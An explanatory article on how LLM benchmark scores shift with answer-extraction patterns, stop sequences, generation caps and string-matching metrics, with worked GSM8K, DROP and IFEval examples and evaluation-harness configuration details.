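# How answer extraction, stop sequences and metric choice change LLM benchmark scores

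## From a model's text to a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items and a procedure that turns a model's responses into a score, usually the percentage of items it answered correctly. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and on many benchmarks nothing restricts what it writes. It may produce half a page of working, then the answer, then an unrequested second question. A program has to find the answer in this text and decide whether it is correct. An evaluation harness is the software that sends the items to the model, collects the text, finds and checks the answers, and computes the score.

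Scoring a model on a benchmark takes seven steps. The harness builds a prompt from each item, often with a few solved examples in front so that the model can copy their layout. The model generates text. Generation ends when the model emits its own end marker, produces a stop sequence (a string that ends generation as soon as it appears), or reaches the generation cap (the maximum number of new tokens per item). An extractor, typically a search pattern, picks the final answer out of the text. Normalisation edits the extracted answer and the reference answer, for instance by deleting commas, so that trivial differences in formatting do not count. A metric compares the two strings; exact match gives 1 if they are identical after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Finally, the harness averages the results over all items.

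Harnesses differ slightly in where they separate extraction, normalisation and scoring. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to a widely used open-source harness, describes a layer of "filters" between the model and the scorer. These filters extract the answer and do some of the normalisation, such as stripping spaces. The metric does the rest. For example, LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists ignoring commas and dollar signs as an option of exact match. Someone tracing what happened to an answer may have to check both the filters and the metric.

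Most of these scoring steps are needed because no program can reliably tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls this the Key Problem. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings agree are the models being tested. Human grading is slow and costs money, and a second model used as a grader adds its own mistakes. Evaluators therefore usually restrict the possible answers enough for a mechanical check to work.

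### Generated text and listed options

Multiple choice narrows the range so far that the model need not write anything. The harness appends each listed option to the question in turn and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the option. For a question x and an option y made of m tokens, the option's score is a sum of logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

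The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. Each token's log probability is negative or zero, so longer options tend to have lower sums. For example, an option with one token of probability 0.2 has a sum of −1.61, and an option with three tokens of probability 0.5 each has a sum of −2.08, so the short option is chosen. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives −1.61 and −0.69, so the long option is chosen instead. Biderman and colleagues describe this correction, a similar one that divides by length in bytes, and a third that subtracts the log probability the option has without the question in front of it. Papers often don't report which scoring method they used.

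Scoring a fixed list of options does not require an extractor, because the harness supplies the options and the result is a position in that list. When the model generates text instead, the answer could appear anywhere and in any form, so a rule has to find it.

Generation is hard to avoid for a benchmark like GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the problems come with no options to rank and models do much better when they write out their working first. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer directly. Evaluators also have to use generation with the many commercial interfaces that do not reveal token probabilities. Likelihood scoring is still useful for small models and for base models,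 which have not been trained to follow instructions and may give the correct answer the highest probability without being able to present it as asked.

A score depends on format even when no extractor is used. Biderman and colleagues ran the open model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% when they compared the likelihoods of the answer texts, and 26.5%, roughly what guessing gives, when they listed the options under letters and compared the likelihoods of the letters. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared extraction and likelihood scoring on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Qwen3-14B got 77.20% when the harness extracted a letter from its written answer, and 75.80% by likelihood with a plain prompt. Its likelihood score was 21.10% when the harness wrapped the question in a chat template,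 the markup that divides a prompt into user and assistant turns. The harness then scored the letters at the first position of the reply, where the model did not reliably put one. The two methods can evidently agree within a couple of points when each suits the prompt. No fixed correction works when they disagree, because the size of the gap varies by model. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

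### What GSM8K, BBH and IFEval contain

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) contains about 8,500 problems written by people, each taking between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. The dataset card on Hugging Face lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, though Cobbe and colleagues round the test set to "1K". Each problem has one numeric answer. The reference solution is a few lines of prose with annotated calculations, and its last line gives the answer after the marker "####", as in "#### 72". Scoring uses only that number, so a model that reaches it by faulty reasoning gets full credit.

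BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, is more varied. Suzgun and colleagues drew it from BIG-bench, a large community collection of tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they kept 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater, and took up to 250 questions from each. Harnesses usually list 27 tasks, because logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each come in three sizes. Inspect Evals' *BBH*, part of a public collection of benchmark code, counts 6,511 questions in total, with 250 in each of 24 tasks and 178, 146 and 187 in the other three. The harness EvalScope sorts the tasks into 17 with lettered options and 10 with free-form answers. A free-form answer may be a truth value, a number or a list of words in alphabetical order, so an extraction rule that works well for "(B)" can be useless on another task.

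IFEval scores responses without reference answers. For *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as staying under a word limit, using no commas, replying in JSON or finishing with an exact phrase. They added one to three of these instructions to each base prompt, used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a short reply that named the wrong person would pass.

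IFEval checks the whole response, so there is no answer to extract, but formatting can still affect the score. A model told to end an email with a certain sentence may put that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then make a plain string comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compute a looser accuracy, stripping such formatting before the check.

The strongest models have little left to gain on the two older sets. They score almost perfectly on BBH and, according to Future AGI's *What Is the GSM8K Math Benchmark?*, a vendor's glossary entry, above 95% on GSM8K in 2026. They can probably gain less than five more points on GSM8K, since contractors who re-solved a sample of its problems still disagreed on 1.7% of them. Future AGI says GSM8K is now used as a regression test, to check that a change to a system has broken nothing. It also still separates small models: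 in Verma's runs, Mistral-7B scored 50.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 93.25%. Verma also tested a compressed copy of Qwen3-14B, which scored 94.92% against the original's 94.31%. The same copy solved five fewer problems out of 164 on a coding benchmark, so passing a regression test on GSM8K is weak evidence about anything except arithmetic.

The other large use is in training research. The training toolkit XTuner includes a GSM8K extractor whose result is used as the reward in reinforcement learning, so an extraction error would affect what the model learns as well as its score. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all 6,511 BBH questions to test methods for estimating how confident a model is. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict IFEval accuracies for whole prompts and for single instructions.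 *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports an average of four IFEval accuracies, two of them loose, so the headline IFEval numbers in the two papers are different quantities.

### One problem through all seven steps

In the first problem of the GSM8K test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. The model has to work out how much she makes a day. The reference solution subtracts to get 9 eggs and multiplies to get 18 dollars, so the target answer is 18.

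*Prompt.* The prompt has to show the model where to put the answer. EvalScope's *GSM8K* prompt gives four solved examples, then asks for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command. Other set-ups give solved examples that end in "####" and rely on the model to imitate them. Suppose the harness uses the "####" format and labels every problem "Question:" and every solution "Answer:".

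*Generation and stopping.* The model writes that 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs and that 9 × 2 is 18, then writes "#### 18" on a new line. A base model may well continue the prompt's pattern and begin another problem with "Question:". If that string is a stop sequence, generation ends there.

Strict extraction accepts an answer only at the prescribed marker, and here it returns the string "18". Normalisation leaves it unchanged. Comparing it with the reference, which is also "18", gives an exact-match score of 1.

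*Averaging.* The problem about Janet's eggs counts for 1/1,319 of the final score, or about 0.08 percentage points. A single set of equally weighted problems has only one sensible average. A benchmark divided into subjects can be averaged over questions or over subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that this choice changes the MMLU result by several points.

### A right answer that scores zero three times

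Now suppose the model solves the same problem and writes it up differently:

```
Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs and sells the other 9. Her daily income: 9 × $2 = $18.00.
```

A teacher would accept this. A harness can reject it at three separate stages.

If the colon is a stop sequence, the text ends at "Her daily income". The last number left is 9, so a harness that takes the last number as the answer marks the item wrong. The GSM8K evaluation on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models did use a colon as a stop sequence, which it took from the LM Evaluation Harness. A low generation cap can also cut answers off. Verma increased Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 0.08% to 93.18% by raising the cap from 8 tokens to 1,024.

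Removing the colon from the list of stop sequences preserves the full sentence, but it contains no "####", so strict extraction finds no answer and the item again scores 0. When Verma applied three extractors to the same stored Qwen3-8B outputs, scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Flexible extraction, which accepts the last number in the text without any marker, does find the right figure. Normalisation then removes the dollar sign and the final full stop, leaving "18.00". The reference is "18", so the answer fails a string comparison, though it would pass a numerical one.

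The order of the fixes matters when looking for the fault, because the first two are both correct but neither changes the score on this item. An evaluator who tried them one at a time could easily conclude that the model can't do the sum.

A score of 0 doesn't show whether the model or the answer extractor made the mistake. In a stored GSM8K record on Hugging Face, the problem is to find the average of three typing speeds, the reference answer is 52, the extracted answer is 34 and the score is 0. The model may have got the arithmetic wrong, or the extractor may have picked up a 34 from the working; one has to read the generated text to find out. The checks for a surprising score in LM Evaluation Harness's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* include whether the filter suits the model's output format.

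Saving the model's outputs makes some of these faults easy to fix by re-scoring, which means applying a new extractor or metric to the stored text without running the model again. The LM Evaluation Harness can run several extractors over one set of outputs and report each one's results in a separate row, as LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters* explains. In the example of Janet's 18 dollars, re-scoring would fix the second and third faults but not the first, because everything after the colon is missing from the file.

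## Deciding where the model's answer ends

After answering the last question in a prompt of worked examples, a base model will often make up another question, and it can continue this way for pages. Stop sequences are mainly used to prevent this. Chat models need them less because they have usually learned to emit an end marker after a reply, but a harness generally applies a task's stop sequences to every model it tests.

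The inference engine, the program that runs the model, stops the output. vLLM, an open-source engine, searches the output for each stop string and cuts the text at the match, according to its *stop checker* documentation. It also removes the matched string, according to its *sampling params* page. The search only compares characters, so a badly chosen stop string can end the output in the middle of the reasoning. If the stop string is a colon, for example, it matches a colon before a calculation as well as one after the word "Question".

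A stop string or the generation cap can cut an output off mid-sentence. The stored text may not show which one did, but the engine records it. If the output reached the cap, its finish reason is "length". If it ended at a stop string, vLLM puts the matching string in the `stop_reason` field, according to a reply in the forum thread *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?* Both fields are worth saving because the truncation rate counts only outputs that reached the cap, so a run can lose hundreds of answers to a bad stop string while that rate stays close to zero.

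### The colon in GSM8K

In 2024 Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was still scoring models with a year-old version of the LM Evaluation Harness. The stop strings for its GSM8K task were ":", "Question:" and "Question". They were presumably meant to stop the model when it began writing another problem, since every problem in the prompt began with "Question:". "Question" alone would have been enough, and the only effect of adding ":" was that a colon in a solution could cut it off partway through.

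*GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, a post by ArkaAbacus on the leaderboard's discussion page, gives an example from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the problem, Greg wants four small jello cups for each of 30 children, and a box makes ten cups and costs $1.25. The model's whole solution read "First, find out how many jello cups Greg needs". The calculation (120 cups, 12 boxes, $15) should have come next, but the model put a colon before it, and generation stopped there. The remaining text contains no digit, so every extractor fails on it.

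*Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* gives a second example, a problem about three typing speeds, where the error is harder to spot. When the colon isn't a stop sequence, the model adds 47, 52 and 57, divides by 3 and correctly ends with "#### 52". On the leaderboard, the text broke off at "divide by 3:". Strict extraction finds no answer there, but flexible extraction returns 3, which looks much more like an arithmetic mistake than a missing answer would.

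Removing ":" from the stop sequences raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9%, and Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, from 67.8% to 88.9%. That is about 67 more correct answers out of 1,319 for the first model and 278 for the second. These figures come from an interested party, since ArkaAbacus published the fix in a repository of AbacusAI, the company that makes the Smaug models. Still, the Llama score also rose, readers can check the cut-off outputs, and the leaderboard's maintainers didn't dispute the fault.

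They did defend their decision to freeze the harness, telling ArkaAbacus that they had done so to give every model exactly the same setup. They wrote that the setup helped on some tasks and hurt on others, "so the overall ranking should be fair".

A fault that all models share cancels out of a comparison only if it lowers each model's score by about the same amount. The colon lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by 5.1 points and that of Smaug, a close relative, by 21.1, so Llama led by 18.0 points with the colon in place and by 2.0 without it. The leaderboard averaged six benchmarks at the time, so the colon alone still shifted the overall difference between these two models by about 2.7 points. To offset this, some other benchmark would have had to favour Smaug by a similar amount, and the maintainers gave no figures to suggest that one did.

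Freezing the code made the scores repeatable, since anyone could install the old version and get the same numbers, though newer versions gave different ones. The maintainers also left the fault in place because they could not feasibly rerun GSM8K on more than 6,000 models. Those are decent reasons to keep an old setting for a while, but an 18-point gap produced this way still doesn't show which model is better at arithmetic.

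### The full stop in DROP

The same leaderboard had already removed a benchmark because of a stop string. In late 2023 it added DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), in which a model has to count, sort or calculate using information from a passage. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on other benchmarks. The score was a word-overlap F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced).

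Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post-mortem on DROP, traces how one answer was scored. The reference answer was 10. The model wrote 10, then two line breaks and the start of an invented passage about a 2011 census. It continued past the answer because the task's only relevant stop string was the full stop.

Normalisation converts numbers to decimal form, so it turned the reference into "10.0". It should still have converted the "10" in the model's output, but it did not split the output at line breaks. The "10", the breaks and the word "Passage:" therefore stayed together as one item, which could not be parsed as a number. A later step removed the breaks and left a bare "10". Since "10" and "10.0" are different strings, the overlap was empty and a correct answer scored 0.

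Even with the normalisation repaired, the model would have lost three quarters of the credit because of the invented passage. The scorer had seven different words from this output, and only one of them could match, which gives a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.25.

Generation stopped at the first full stop, which cut off answers with a decimal point, so 12.25 became 12. A team from Zeno, whose tool displays model outputs for inspection, examined the results of five models with Hugging Face and found no correct decimal answers. It also found that good models with long outputs scored lower. The better a model imitated the prompt's layout, the more likely it was to add a blank line and a new passage after its answer, and the extra words lowered its F1 score.

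Hugging Face tried re-scoring the stored outputs, cutting each one at its first line break. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which is fair evidence that the stop string had caused much of the problem. But re-scoring could not recover digits that were never generated. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the model's answer began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Of the other outputs, 40% ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. Including the normalisation failures, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to regenerate more than half the answers, and the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time. There was also no obvious bug to fix, because the harness followed the official DROP code very strictly. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

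Neither setting is still in use. The LM Evaluation Harness dropped the colon while the leaderboard was still using it. A GSM8K guide on SkillsMP, a third-party site, lists "Question:" and two special end markers as the standard stop strings. Later in 2024, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard. The announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, introduces six benchmarks, none of which is GSM8K or DROP. In it, Hugging Face acknowledges that the colon had unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models, but also says it dropped GSM8K because some fine-tuning datasets contained it. The team also spent a couple of weeks reading through task code and outputs, loosened stop rules that were too strict, and added support for chat templates. Several models, mostly from the company 01-ai, had scored 0 on GSM8K because of the old limitations but did decently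 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

### How the score depends on the cap

The cap can do as much damage as a stop string, though the damage is easier to detect. Verma varied the cap for Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set, keeping everything else fixed, including the prompts and the strict extraction rule. In a second run, Verma tested caps up to 4,096 tokens and recorded how many tokens the model used.

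| Generation cap (tokens) | Accuracy, first run | Truncation rate, first run | Accuracy, second run | Mean tokens used, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% | | |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% | | |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% | | |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% | | |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% | 93.25% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | | | 93.25% | 290.7 |
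| 4,096 | | | 93.18% | 293.3 |

Where the runs overlap, they differ by at most one problem. Nearly all of the increase falls between 128 and 512 tokens, which makes sense because solutions average about 290 tokens. The curve is flat above 1,024 tokens. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 changed the final answer on seven problems, but corrected none and made one right answer wrong. By contrast, going from 256 to 1,024 tokens on a subset of 512 problems corrected 197 answers and made no right answer wrong.

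In the 256-token row, only 40.8% of the outputs finished, yet 51.55% were right, so at least a tenth of all the problems were marked correct on an output that the cap had cut off. Presumably the model had written its "####" line by then and was carrying on with something else. In the 64-token row, every output was truncated, and about 30 problems were still correct. The truncation rate therefore overstates the number of lost answers. It is a good warning sign, but adding it to the accuracy doesn't give the true score.

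A high cap usually adds little computation. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average output by three tokens, because a model usually stops when it finishes its answer. The rare outputs that never finish can hold up a run, and Verma didn't measure how long those get.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models, such as Qwen3 in its thinking mode, write their reasoning first, close it with a special marker, and then give the answer. The cap on output length has to cover both parts. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual mistake, which is to copy a cap from an evaluation of non-reasoning models. The reasoning then uses the whole cap, and the harness scores a response that contains no final answer.

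Verma's own run with thinking switched on is an extreme case. At a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B spent an average of 256 tokens on reasoning and none on an answer. Every output was truncated, and accuracy was 8.4%. With thinking off, the same cap gave 51.55%. Anyone who saw only the two accuracies might conclude that thinking makes the model worse at arithmetic. (The 8.4% probably comes from outputs in which the extractor happened on the right number somewhere in the unfinished working.)

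A cap that suits one model can therefore distort a comparison with another, much as the colon did. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4, which answers directly, scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens per answer, and the related Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with about 6,066. Under a cap of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.48%, while non-reasoning models in the study stayed fairly stable. The capped score is the relevant one for someone who will deploy the model with that limit, but it is far too low as a measure of whether the model can do the problems.

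Even large caps still cut off some outputs, because models now write more. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, GPT-5.6-Terra never reached a cap of 128,000 tokens in 500 single attempts. Qwen3.8-27B did reach it, and its score rose 3.2 points to 70.0% when the cap rose to 250,000. Many of the outputs that hit the limit in the study already contained a complete solution, as some of the truncated GSM8K outputs must have.

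Truncation can also distort how accuracy varies with problem size. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems of increasing size, with reasoning at medium effort. Between 3% and 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format, and the study counted them as wrong. Most of these responses were to problems of intermediate size. In three of the four formats, accuracy therefore did not change steadily with size, which could easily be mistaken for a property of how the model adds. Leaving out the truncated responses would have raised accuracy at some intermediate sizes by up to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the model's overall grade on each task would have stayed the same.

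Leaving out the attempts that hit the token cap also biases the score, probably upward, because a model is likely to run out of tokens on problems that are harder than average for it. *GVS5H* uses this calculation as a bound. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B scores 71.8% when only the attempts that produced code are counted and 66.8% when the attempts without code are included as failures. The run with the larger cap scored between the two, at 70.0%. Where the two treatments differ by as much as 0.58, as in the addition problems, the evaluation needs a larger cap before anyone interprets it.

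Sometimes a larger token cap makes little difference. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the cap from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for versions of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The truncation rates hardly moved, so most of the outputs that overran the first cap also overran the second. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* warns that reasoning models are prone to loops and repetition, which would explain these outputs, although the doubling experiment doesn't establish it. If a model still hasn't answered with twice as many tokens, it seems fair to attribute the zero to the model rather than the cap. Raising the cap once and rechecking the truncation rate is a simple way to tell whether the cap was too low or the model was failing to finish.

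### Stripping the reasoning text

A complete output can still get the wrong score if the harness checks the reasoning along with the answer. In IFEval, for example, an instruction to use no commas applies to the reply, but a checker that receives the whole output will mark the instruction as broken if the reasoning contains a comma. It will also count the reasoning toward a word limit.

In August 2025, EleutherAI added a `think_end_token` option to its LM Evaluation Harness (*lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes*, 2025). The user specifies the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and the harness removes the reasoning from the output before scoring it. Because the removal happens after generation, the reasoning still counts toward the token cap, and a cap that is too small can still cut the model off before it answers.

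A related option, `enable_thinking`, turns reasoning on for models that allow it. For a while, users could set it without naming the end marker, and the configuration failed silently. Version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) requires the marker whenever thinking is on. It also no longer passes a task's stop strings to vLLM when the model is a reasoning model. The release notes give no reason, but it is probably that thousands of tokens of reasoning may include a blank line or a restatement of the problem under the heading "Question:", and a stop string that matched there would end the output before the answer.

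Sometimes the model reaches the cap before it writes the closing marker. The cleanup tool in NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup* keeps the unfinished reasoning by default, so flexible extraction takes the last number of a half-done calculation, which is usually wrong. With the setting reversed, the harness gets an empty answer. The item normally scores 0 either way, but empty answers make the problem easier to diagnose because the extraction rate drops sharply instead of staying high. Some servers avoid this choice by returning the reasoning in a separate field. NVIDIA notes that an unfinished response then leaves the answer field empty, and that some benchmarks raise errors when this happens.

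NVIDIA's evaluator also counts how many reasoning blocks start and how many finish. In its sample log, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning and all of those blocks finished, so the cap was large enough. For reasoning models, this count is more informative than the truncation rate because it separates outputs that never reached the answer from those that reached it and kept going.

### Choosing stop strings and a cap

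A stop string should mark the start of the next item and never occur in a correct answer. In a prompt laid out with "Question:" and "Answer:", "Question:" meets both conditions for nearly all problems. A colon or full stop is unsuitable because correct answers can contain either. Many models also leave blank lines between the steps of a solution, so a blank line is a poor choice even though the harness puts one between solved examples by default, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*. The stop string has to change when the prompt's labels do. BBH's solved examples use other labels, and a translated prompt may no longer contain the word "Question". The colon was not the last fault of this kind, as EleutherAI's release notes for version 0.4.10 list a fix to the stop rules of MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, in the languages of the Iberian peninsula.

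When in doubt, using fewer stop strings is safer, because an evaluator can trim an output that runs on, as Hugging Face did with DROP, but can't restore one that stopped too early. Base models will waste some tokens as a result.

In the LM Evaluation Harness both settings sit under `generation_kwargs` in a task's YAML file, `until` for the stop strings and `max_gen_toks` for the cap. One mistake there is easy to make and hard to see:

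```
until: ['\n']    # a backslash followed by the letter n
until: ["\n"]    # a line break
```

LM Evaluation Harness's troubleshooting page explains that YAML processes escape sequences only inside double quotes. In single quotes, `\n` remains a backslash followed by an n, which the model will almost never write, so the stop string almost never matches. No error message appears. The outputs run on, and a base model will often continue until it reaches the cap. If the truncation rate rises suddenly after an edit to the stop list, the quotation marks are the first thing to check.

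A trial run on a few dozen items catches most of these faults. The harness's `--limit` option restricts the number of items, and `--write_out` prints sample prompts, which show whether the stop string matches the layout. Sorting the outputs by how they ended then helps find answers that were cut off, since nearly all outputs that ended at a stop string should contain a final answer. On the old leaderboard, sorting Smaug's outputs this way would have revealed many solutions that ended at a colon without a "####".

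Verma recommends choosing the cap by running a sweep on a separate set of items. The evaluator raises the cap until the truncation rate is close to zero, picks the smallest value whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the plateau, and confirms it on a second set. For Qwen3-8B without thinking, a tolerance of two points would allow a cap of 512 tokens, while half a point would require 1,024. Published results should report the cap, the truncation rate, the stopping conditions, and the median and upper percentiles of output length.

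The sweep needs repeating for each combination of model, task, prompt and thinking mode. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the harm from a low cap varies by model and dataset and is worst on long problems, so a cap taken from someone else's configuration or the harness's defaults is only a starting point. For example, the default cap for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose to 2,048 tokens in version 0.4.9, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, while NVIDIA's example configuration for the same benchmark allows 32,768 with reasoning switched on.

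## Finding the number in a GSM8K answer

Once the model has finished its solution, the harness still has to find the number in it. For GSM8K, the LM Evaluation Harness does this twice. It runs two extractors over the same text and prints a score for each, in rows with the labels "strict-match" and "flexible-extract". Each extractor is a regular expression, a search pattern that spells out which characters may follow one another:

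```
strict-match       #### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)
flexible-extract   (-?[$0-9.,]{2,})|(-?[0-9]+)
```

The strict pattern matches four hash signs, one space, an optional minus sign, and then an unbroken run of digits, full stops and commas. It returns only the part in parentheses, which excludes the hash signs. The flexible pattern requires no marker. It matches two or more consecutive digits, dollar signs, full stops or commas. Failing that, it matches a run of digits of any length, which covers single-character answers such as "9".

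A solution usually contains several numbers, so the flexible pattern nearly always matches in more than one place. The flexible rule keeps the last match, while the strict rule keeps the first. Both rules also include a step named `take_first`. According to the LM Evaluation Harness page on filters, this step picks the first response when the model has answered the same problem several times. It does not affect which number in a response counts.

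When a pattern matches nothing, the extractor returns "[invalid]", which matches no reference answer, so the item scores 0. The extraction rate is the share of entries in the log that are not "[invalid]".

Exact match then cleans up the extracted answer and the reference before comparing them. A configuration that zhuqiangLu posted in *fail to reproduce Deepseek-math result* (2024), adapted from one of the harness's own GSM8K tasks, deletes every comma, every dollar sign, everything up to and including the "####" marker, and a full stop at the end. The deletion up to the marker reduces the stored reference solution to its final number. The harness compares the results as strings and never converts them to numbers.

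### Eight endings under both rules

The table shows the results of applying both rules to eight ways of ending a solution to the problem about Janet's eggs. Each cell gives the extracted text and the resulting score. The reference answer is 18, except in the row with 1,800, where it is 1800.

| End of the output | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| `#### 18` | `18`: 1 | `18`: 1 |
| `The answer is $18.` | `[invalid]`: 0 | `$18.`: 1 |
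| `#### 18.00` | `18.00`: 0 | `18.00`: 0 |
| `#### 1,800` | `1,800`: 1 | `1,800`: 1 |
| `\boxed{18}` | `[invalid]`: 0 | `18`: 1 |
| `$\boxed{18}$.` | `[invalid]`: 0 | `$.`: 0 |
| `#### 18`, then `Confidence: 95%` | `18`: 1 | `95`: 0 |
| `#### 18`, then `Problem: Tom has 5 pens and buys 3 more.` | `18`: 1 | `3`: 0 |

All eight solutions are correct. Strict and flexible extraction each give credit for four of them, but only two solutions get credit under both.

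The two totals are equal even though the rules disagree on four of the eight outputs, because the disagreements cancel.

The strict rule fails on a dollar sign because extraction comes before normalisation. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) gives the example "#### $21", for which the strict rule returns "[invalid]". Exact match would have deleted the dollar sign, but the pattern had already failed on it. The training toolkit Oumi has a similar flaw in its GSM8K code, which deletes dollar signs only after applying a strict pattern that can't return them, so the deletion has no effect.

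Both rules extract "18.00", which the string comparison then rejects, as in the earlier example. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, avoids this for free-form answers by removing thousands separators and percent signs, then comparing the values numerically. According to *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026), the official GSM8K scorer removes only commas, so it rejects "#### 18.", which the LM Evaluation Harness accepts.

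The oddest row is the boxed answer between dollar signs. LaTeX encloses mathematics in dollar signs, so a model will often end a sentence with `$\boxed{18}$.` The closing dollar sign and the full stop are adjacent and both on the flexible pattern's list of characters, so the pattern matches them as a number. Flexible extraction takes this match because it comes last, and normalisation then deletes both characters, leaving an empty string. Most of the solved examples in zhuqiangLu's configuration end this way, so a model that copied that ending would score 0 under flexible extraction. The configuration avoids the problem by using DeepSeek's extraction code. An answer followed by a sentence that ends in three dots fails for the same reason.

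In the last two rows, the model keeps writing after its answer, and flexible extraction does worse than strict extraction. The stop sequence "Question:" would not have cut off the invented problem, because the model labelled it "Problem:".

### First match or last match

The strict rule takes the number after the first "####" marker. If a base model goes on to invent and solve a second problem, the text contains two "####" lines, but the rule still extracts the answer to the real problem.

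The same choice can also mark a correct answer wrong. In Markdown, which many chat models use for formatting, four hash signs and a space begin a small heading. If a solution contains the heading "#### 1. Count the eggs", the strict rule matches "1." and the item scores 0, even if "#### 18" follows. A model that writes "#### 17" and then corrects it to "#### 18" also gets no credit.

Oumi's strict rule uses the same pattern as the harness but takes the last match. This handles headings and corrections but fails when the model invents more problems after its answer. To save time, XTuner searches only the last 300 characters of a long output. This is described in a code comment as a safe approximation for 300 tokens, but 300 characters of English is about 75 tokens. If a model marked its answer and then added a long paragraph of explanation, the search would miss the answer.

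The official scorer takes the first match, as the harness does. *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* adds a second extractor that collects every answer the response explicitly asserts, whether after a marker, in a box or in a phrase. It returns a value only if all of these answers agree, and otherwise leaves the item unresolved. This avoids guessing, but someone must then decide how to count the unresolved items.

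The label "strict" doesn't identify a single rule, even within one harness. The LM Evaluation Harness has another GSM8K task, `gsm8k_cot`, whose solved examples end in a sentence instead of a marker. Its "strict-match" row requires "The answer is" followed by a number, according to *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026). A correct answer written as "#### 18" therefore scores 1 under the `gsm8k` "strict-match" rule and 0 under the `gsm8k_cot` one. Task authors choose these labels themselves. In an example in lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics*, the "strict-match" pattern accepts only digits after "The answer is", so it would extract 1 from "The answer is 1,800". The "flexible-match" rule beside it has no search pattern.

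### One set of outputs, three scores

Verma measured how much the extractor alone can change the score. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 test problems once, with a 512-token generation cap, and Verma scored the stored text with three extraction rules.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrase or equals sign, then last number | 720 | 54.59% |

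The last-number rule found 33 more correct answers than the marker rule. Verma inspected the outputs and found that the last-number rule recovered answers from some responses that continued after the marker or gave a later final value. In the table of eight endings, however, text after the marker made the last-number rule miss a correct answer. The effect of the extra text depends on what the model writes there, so Verma is right not to recommend the last-number rule in general.

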